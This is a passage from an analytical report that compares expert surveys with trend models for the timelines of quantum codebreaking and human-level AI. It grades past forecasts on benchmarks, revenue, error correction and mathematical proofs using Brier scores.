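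Filtering the simulations this way is reasonable, but it relies on a small, extreme share of them just after the model has missed something important. It also relies heavily on one measurement at one company. If the true acceleration is at the low end of METR's range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, and much of the case for the revision would disappear. Better measurements may be hard to get. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

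### Later in one field, earlier in the other

| | Broad expert survey | Trend model |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum codebreaking | 50% chance of a CRQC between 2036 and 2041 | 50% chance by early 2050 (Sevilla and Riedel); simulations centered on about 2052 (Gershteyn and Alber) |
| AI | 50% chance of HLMI by 2047; about 20% chance of AGI by 2039, as LEAP defines it | 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) |

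Surveys and trend models disagree about AI partly because they define their milestones differently. HLMI includes physical work, while TED-AI does not. An Automated Coder is a much easier target than either, so it would be a mistake to compare its date with the 2047 figure for HLMI.

The closest match for TED-AI is LEAP's AGI, which also leaves out physical work. But LEAP's AGI has to beat a 90th-percentile professional, while TED-AI has to match the top experts. TED-AI has the earlier forecast date even though it is the harder target, so the difference in required abilities can't explain the gap.

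Two other differences in the questions help explain the gap. LEAP's date includes the delay before most panelists agree that AGI exists, and the AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If there were a 40% chance of a slowdown that would rule out TED-AI before 2028, a 50% forecast would fall to 30%, which is still higher than LEAP's figure for a date more than ten years later. LEAP's panelists also answered in April and May, before METR's report, and some would probably give earlier dates now.

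Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what each model leaves out. Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated hardware progress but held fixed the resources needed for the attack, which later fell. Quantum experts expected such a fall, so they gave earlier dates than the trend. The AI trend models extrapolate progress in programming and research inside AI companies, where it is fastest and easiest to measure. Skeptics usually point to factors the trend doesn't cover, such as jobs with no clear test of success or a shortage of useful training data. These would mostly slow AI down, so experts who take them seriously give later dates than the trend.

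The AI models also include a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Quantum computers do little to help build the next quantum computer, so the quantum models have no such loop, and Gershteyn and Alber's model has a lag instead.

The AI trend doubles so quickly that raising the target delays the forecast date only a little. If an Automated Coder needed an uplift of 200 instead of 20, Kokotajlo's formula would still give a date in 2029. By contrast, requiring ten times as many qubits would add 3 to 8 years to a quantum forecast that assumes a fixed requirement. An expert who puts AGI in 2050 must therefore doubt that the AI trend will continue, or that automating AI research would soon lead to the automation of other work, because a somewhat higher target wouldn't delay the date that much.

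People who build models also choose their inputs, and some have a view to defend. Sevilla and Riedel wanted to challenge aggressive predictions about quantum computing. AI Futures Project members were known for predicting early dates before they built their current model, and they use their most recent forecasts to argue for a pause in frontier AI development. In quantum computing, too, whether a model gives earlier or later dates than a survey depends on its inputs. Mejia and colleagues, who extrapolated company roadmaps instead of past records, got earlier dates than the GRI panel.

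The disagreement in quantum computing should be easier to settle, because both sides can put the latest resource estimate into the formula. In AI, a modeler and a skeptic could agree on every measurement of coding speed and still be 20 years apart on when machines will be able to do every job besides coding.

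## How the forecasts have fared against events

No CRQC is publicly known to exist, and no machine can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The main forecasts in both fields are unresolved, and some will remain so for decades. But experts have also forecast test scores, company revenues and mathematical proofs, and many of those forecasts can now be checked.

Researchers often mark such forecasts with the Brier score. If *p* is the probability a forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score for one question is

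(*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance scores 0.64 if it happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 20%, the expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. Answering 5% would raise the expected score to 0.18, and answering 50% would raise it to 0.25, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe.

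### No machine yet

The GRI panel's five-year forecasts from 2019 and 2020 have expired, and those from 2021 are expiring now. No CRQC is publicly known, so the lowest probability estimates have been the most accurate. In 2019, fewer than a quarter of the panel thought a CRQC likely even by 2030, so few of them can have expected one by 2024.

Correctly predicting that no CRQC will appear within five years is only weak evidence of forecasting skill. Suppose one expert gave a CRQC a 1% chance within five years and another gave it 14%, the upper five-year average in the 2024 edition. If five years passed without one, a reader who had trusted both experts equally should raise their trust in the first only from 50% to 53.5%, because the first expert had considered that outcome 99% likely and the second 86%. Later editions add little evidence because their five-year windows overlap, so their forecasts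 are tested against much of the same period without a CRQC.

The 2016 ESPAI is also hard to judge. Its pooled forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025. HLMI did not arrive, but that was the likely outcome whether the right figure was 10% or 1%. In both fields, the only people who have clearly been wrong are those who were confident that a codebreaking quantum computer or HLMI would arrive early.

The GRI questionnaires also ask experts to name the next essential steps toward a working machine. The experts answer in words, without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, but some of their comments can be checked. In 2023, Frank Wilhelm-Mauch was still waiting for error-corrected qubits to break even, which Google's did about a year later.

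### Willow and the meaning of fault tolerance

In 2020, Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated from hardware records and gave less than a 5% chance that anyone would demonstrate proof-of-concept fault-tolerant computation on superconducting hardware before 2026. A fault-tolerant computer gives reliable answers even though its parts keep making errors.

In December 2024, Google announced Willow, a superconducting chip with 105 qubits. Google's engineers stored a logical qubit in grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 data qubits, and each step up in size cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.14. The largest version used 101 physical qubits, including those that check for errors. It failed in about 0.14% of error-correction cycles and kept its state 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. Physicists had sought this result for decades because it means that adding more qubits of the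 same quality makes the logical qubit more reliable instead of less.

Whether Willow refutes the forecast depends on what counts as success. In Sevilla and Riedel's model, proof of concept means a score of 1 on their index of generalized logical qubits, which requires one logical qubit with an error rate of about one in 10¹⁸. Willow's two-qubit operations fail about three times in a thousand. At that rate, the model requires roughly 15,000 physical qubits for each logical qubit, so Willow scores about 0.007. Google's measurements imply a similar shortfall. Reducing Willow's logical error rate from 0.14% to one in 10¹⁸ would take about 46 more enlargements of its qubit grid, which would then need almost 20,000 physical qubits.

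| What counts as success | Reached on superconducting hardware before 2026? | Brier score for a 5% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One logical qubit with an error rate of one in 10¹⁸ | No | 0.0025 |
| A logical qubit that outlasts its best physical qubit and improves as it grows | Yes, in 2024 | 0.90 |
| A reliable calculation on several logical qubits | No, only basic operations | 0.0025 |

The last row is the closest to what most readers would call "computation." In 2025, Google researchers used another error-correcting code to perform basic operations on logical qubits and transfer a state between them, but the transfer had a fidelity of only 87 to 91%. A Harvard-led team went further the same year with up to 448 neutral atoms. The forecast covered only superconducting machines, so that experiment doesn't count against it.

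The forecast was therefore correct under the model's definition, but it badly misled any planner who took it to mean that error correction would not work before 2026. An error rate of one in 10¹⁸ is a sensible target for a long attack on RSA-2048, but far stricter than a demonstration needs. The Willow result is also more informative than the absence of a CRQC, because some skeptics doubted that error correction would ever produce a net benefit on real hardware and would have assigned the result a very low probability.

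### Tasks that arrived early or late

AI researchers have made many more checkable forecasts than quantum computing experts have. ESPAI gives a year for each task by which respondents thought AI had a 50% chance of succeeding. If these forecasts are well calibrated, AI should achieve about half the tasks before their dates.

In 2016, respondents expected AI to match people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026 and driving trucks by 2027. Language models were writing passable school essays by the end of 2022, more than three years early. The respondents also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee by about 2022, but none could. The 2023 respondents thought there was at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment website by 2028, and the same for fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further for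 a particular purpose), and coding agents can already do both.

Such checks are biased toward finding that experts' forecasts were too late. A task forecast for 2050 can already have happened early, but it can't be late until after 2050. A list of milestones that AI has reached so far will therefore contain many forecasts that were too cautious, even if the whole set is well calibrated. A fairer check would add up the probabilities that respondents gave to each of the 39 tasks from 2023 happening by the end of 2026, and compare the total with the number that had happened.

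### The 2022 tournament

Questions with a fixed closing date avoid this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. In it, 169 domain experts and superforecasters predicted events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

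On those 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The AI questions look quite different. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
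| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. The same few language models drove all four results, so anyone who underestimated those models would have been wrong on all four. The evidence may therefore favor the experts by little more than a single ratio between the two columns, about 3 to 1. Treating the results as independent and multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1.

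The experts' lead on AI may owe something to a general optimism about technology, which is another reason for caution. They expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

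Other AI forecasting contests have ranked the groups differently. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt organized forecasts of scores on tests including MATH and MMLU, and a follow-up contest covered results for 2023. Nearly all forecasters expected too little progress both times, and *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)*, a review of AI dangers, quotes the finding that "experts underpredicted progress even more."

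Individual participants in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions favored such rules because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to do slightly better than the no-change rule but not to beat the trend rule. This supports pooling answers, as all the timeline surveys do. It also makes it harder to dismiss a trend model just because a panel of experts disagrees with it.

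### Benchmarks right, revenue wrong

A more enthusiastic group did better on benchmarks. In a survey described in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had come through the organizers' newsletter or posts on X, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
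|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

"About right" is a fair summary of the forecasts, although two were more than ten points too low. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. During that time OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered late had much less of the rise left to predict.

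They did worse on money. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. (Annualized revenue is the current rate of earning projected over a full year.) Part of the error came from the questionnaire, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true starting figure at about $6.4 billion. If respondents had expected the same growth from there, their forecast would have been

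16 × (6.4 / 4.7) = $21.8 billion

The outdated figure therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the shortfall. The rest arose because the forecasters underestimated growth, even though they were probably more bullish about AI than almost any other group.

They overestimated how much the public would care. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. They also had to say whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the Brier score of the median answers is

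(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.26

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to show a lack of skill, but the contrast with the benchmarks makes sense. Forecasters can extrapolate from a benchmark's published history, whereas they have no such history for a company's decision to change a rating.

### LEAP's first results

LEAP's experts are less committed to short timelines, and their early forecasts have mostly been too low. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they predicted the best score any AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the median forecast for 2030, on one set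 of problems within weeks of the survey closing.

A reader's comment on that post makes the jump look less dramatic. The set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. With so few problems, one or two lucky solutions change the score a lot. The forecast was still too low, because it was for the best score on any set, and the institute says that will now be at least 33%.

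The panel made a similar mistake about METR's time horizon, the length of programming task that AI can complete with 80% success. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Experts gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so eight hours was less than two and a half doublings away.

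### A mathematical proof that forecasters may lose points for predicting

The largest surprise was in mathematics. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

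ESPAI's respondents had expected a long wait. In 2023 they gave 22 years even for proving theorems fit for top journals, as VentureBeat reported, and their 27 years for a problem like those on the Clay list turned out to be less than three. A forecaster who thinks success equally likely in every remaining year, with a 50% chance within 27 years, gives the first three years a chance of

1 − 0.5^(3/27) = 7%

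The result was thus unlikely by their forecast, though not impossible.

AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, in a fourth round of ESPAI, reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The respondents' median date for solving such a problem was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. So less than two years before the Navier–Stokes proof, the typical researcher still expected to wait about 30 years.

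LEAP's experts came closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. Many of the more confident experts cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that DeepMind and a group of mathematicians might solve one within a year or a year and a half. A more doubtful expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who thought AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. Hassabis was almost right about the timing, but a different company solved one first.

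The LEAP experts' forecast may nevertheless score better than its critics expect. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. To count by the end of 2027, a proof would have had to appear before the end of 2025. The superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed this and gave 2%, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* recounts. The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no," and the scores will be:

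| Forecast for 2027 | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mayland, 2% | 0.0004 |
| Median expert, 10% | 0.01 |
| Someone who foresaw the 2026 proofs but ignored the rule, 90% | 0.81 |

The person who best understood AI's mathematical ability would get by far the worst score. The median of 10% also suggests that many experts overlooked or forgot the two-year rule.

Even the outcome of the 2030 question is uncertain. If a journal publishes one of the proofs in 2027, the Clay Institute could recognize it in 2029. But the institute took more than seven years to recognize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of its prize problems solved earlier. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median. Those forecasts combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about how quickly a committee acts, and a yes-or-no outcome can't separate them. ESPAI's question doesn't require the institute to recognize a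 proof, so it is the better test of what researchers believed about AI.

### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, collected many of these results in October 2026. Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. In Todd's account, superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd writes that a reader would have done "pretty well" by assuming that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

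Some forecasts have been much too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, and they passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

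But the choice of questions affects how accurate the forecasters look. Most of the scorecard concerns benchmarks, time horizons and revenue, all of which were rising steeply. One burst of progress in language models would make forecasters wrong on all of them, so they are far from independent tests. Forecasters did well on measures that hardly changed. Like most others, Todd expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none.

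Todd relied mainly on a personal article from 2025 and on LEAP, and checked their forecasts before many of the deadlines had passed. AI had already exceeded some forecasts for the end of 2026, but none for that date could yet be shown to be too high. LEAP's forecast for driverless taxis may turn out to be an example of one that was. The median expert expected them to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27% in late 2024, which requires the share to triple every year. Mayland expected it to double every year and reach 2.2%. If Mayland is right, the experts will have been too optimistic about AI by a factor of three.

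Todd's harshest self-criticism concerns a 7% estimate that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027, which Todd calls "woefully off." Todd is right to be embarrassed by the reasoning, but if the estimate was an answer to LEAP's question, it will probably receive an excellent Brier score of about 0.005.

How accurate company leaders appear depends most on the grading rules. Todd's rule allows a leader's forecast to come true up to three times later than promised. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades forecasts by their stated dates, and by September 2026 it had counted one hit and four misses. The hit was gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter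 than any human by the end of 2025. The website picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, so a low success rate is unsurprising.

Both scorecards can be right, because a leader whose forecasts are always nine months early is a poor guide for someone signing a contract with a deadline but quite a good one for someone choosing between 2027 and 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)*, which covers LEAP's first rounds, found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts were far more modest than the leaders' warnings. Results so far on benchmarks and revenue have been closer to the leaders' forecasts than to the panel's. The leaders' deadlines for AI that surpasses people at almost everything have yet to pass or, in Musk's case, were missed.

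*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, is a very aggressive forecast with many checkable details. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the scenario's measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure averaged over categories, and averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. With more data in July, they raised the main figure to about 75%. The scenario was too fast overall but too slow on revenue. Its leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's annualized revenue that month at around $65 billion.

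### From benchmarks to HLMI

AI researchers' HLMI date cannot be corrected simply by scaling it in proportion to their error on mathematics. They expected the mathematical milestone to take 27 years and it took about three, an error by a factor of nine. Dividing their 24-year wait for HLMI by nine gives less than three years, which would have put HLMI in the middle of 2026, but it did not arrive then.

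The date of HLMI depends on the last task that AI learns to do. Suppose a researcher in 2023 expected AI to solve famous mathematical problems by 2050 and to wire a new house by 2055. HLMI requires both, so the researcher's date for it could be no earlier than 2055. If AI solves the mathematical problems in 2026 instead, the HLMI date changes only if the researcher also revises the estimate for wiring. That might be reasonable, because a system that can do original mathematics may speed up research on robots, or because the researcher may have underestimated progress in mathematics and robotics for the same reason.

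People can underestimate future benchmark scores and still be right about HLMI, or predict the scores well and be wrong about HLMI if good scores don't translate into useful work. RE-Bench, for example, has tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. Much of their disagreement is about how far benchmarks measure progress toward HLMI, so they could predict the same scores and still give dates many years apart.

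In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Those who expected it later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. This evidence is indirect, because those views concern catastrophes rather than HLMI dates, and only some of the questions were about AI. Neither study gives a reason to prefer one group's HLMI date because of its record on nearer questions.

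Revenue may be a better guide than test scores, because customers pay for useful work. Even enthusiasts underestimated revenue, which counts against the view that AI is only getting better at tests. But a company can earn $65 billion a year from programming and office work without any progress on physical tasks such as laundry, and economic output has so far changed little.

The AI Futures Project used its near-term record to adjust its dates. Its scenario has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or later once they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff. Nine months afterwards, METR's estimates of how much AI was speeding up research implied that progress was five months ahead of the scenario, and Lifland and colleagues moved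 their dates earlier. Both adjustments were reasonable responses to the latest measurement. They went in opposite directions because progress was behind the scenario on the average of many measures but ahead of it on how much AI was speeding up research at one company.

An analyst could test the link more directly with the published ESPAI answers, because many respondents dated both HLMI and a few narrower tasks. They could check whether respondents who expected the mathematical problems to be solved latest also gave the latest HLMI dates. If so, the proofs of 2026 would be a reason to trust those late HLMI dates less, but the proofs would be little help in judging anyone's HLMI forecast if the two sets of answers were unrelated.

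The 2022 tournament included a question about AGI itself that will test the forecasts more directly when it resolves in 2030. Participants predicted whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If Bostrom says yes, both groups will have poor Brier scores, at 0.98 and 0.83 respectively. If he doesn't, they will score 0.0001 and 0.008, and the result will provide almost no evidence about which group understood AI better.
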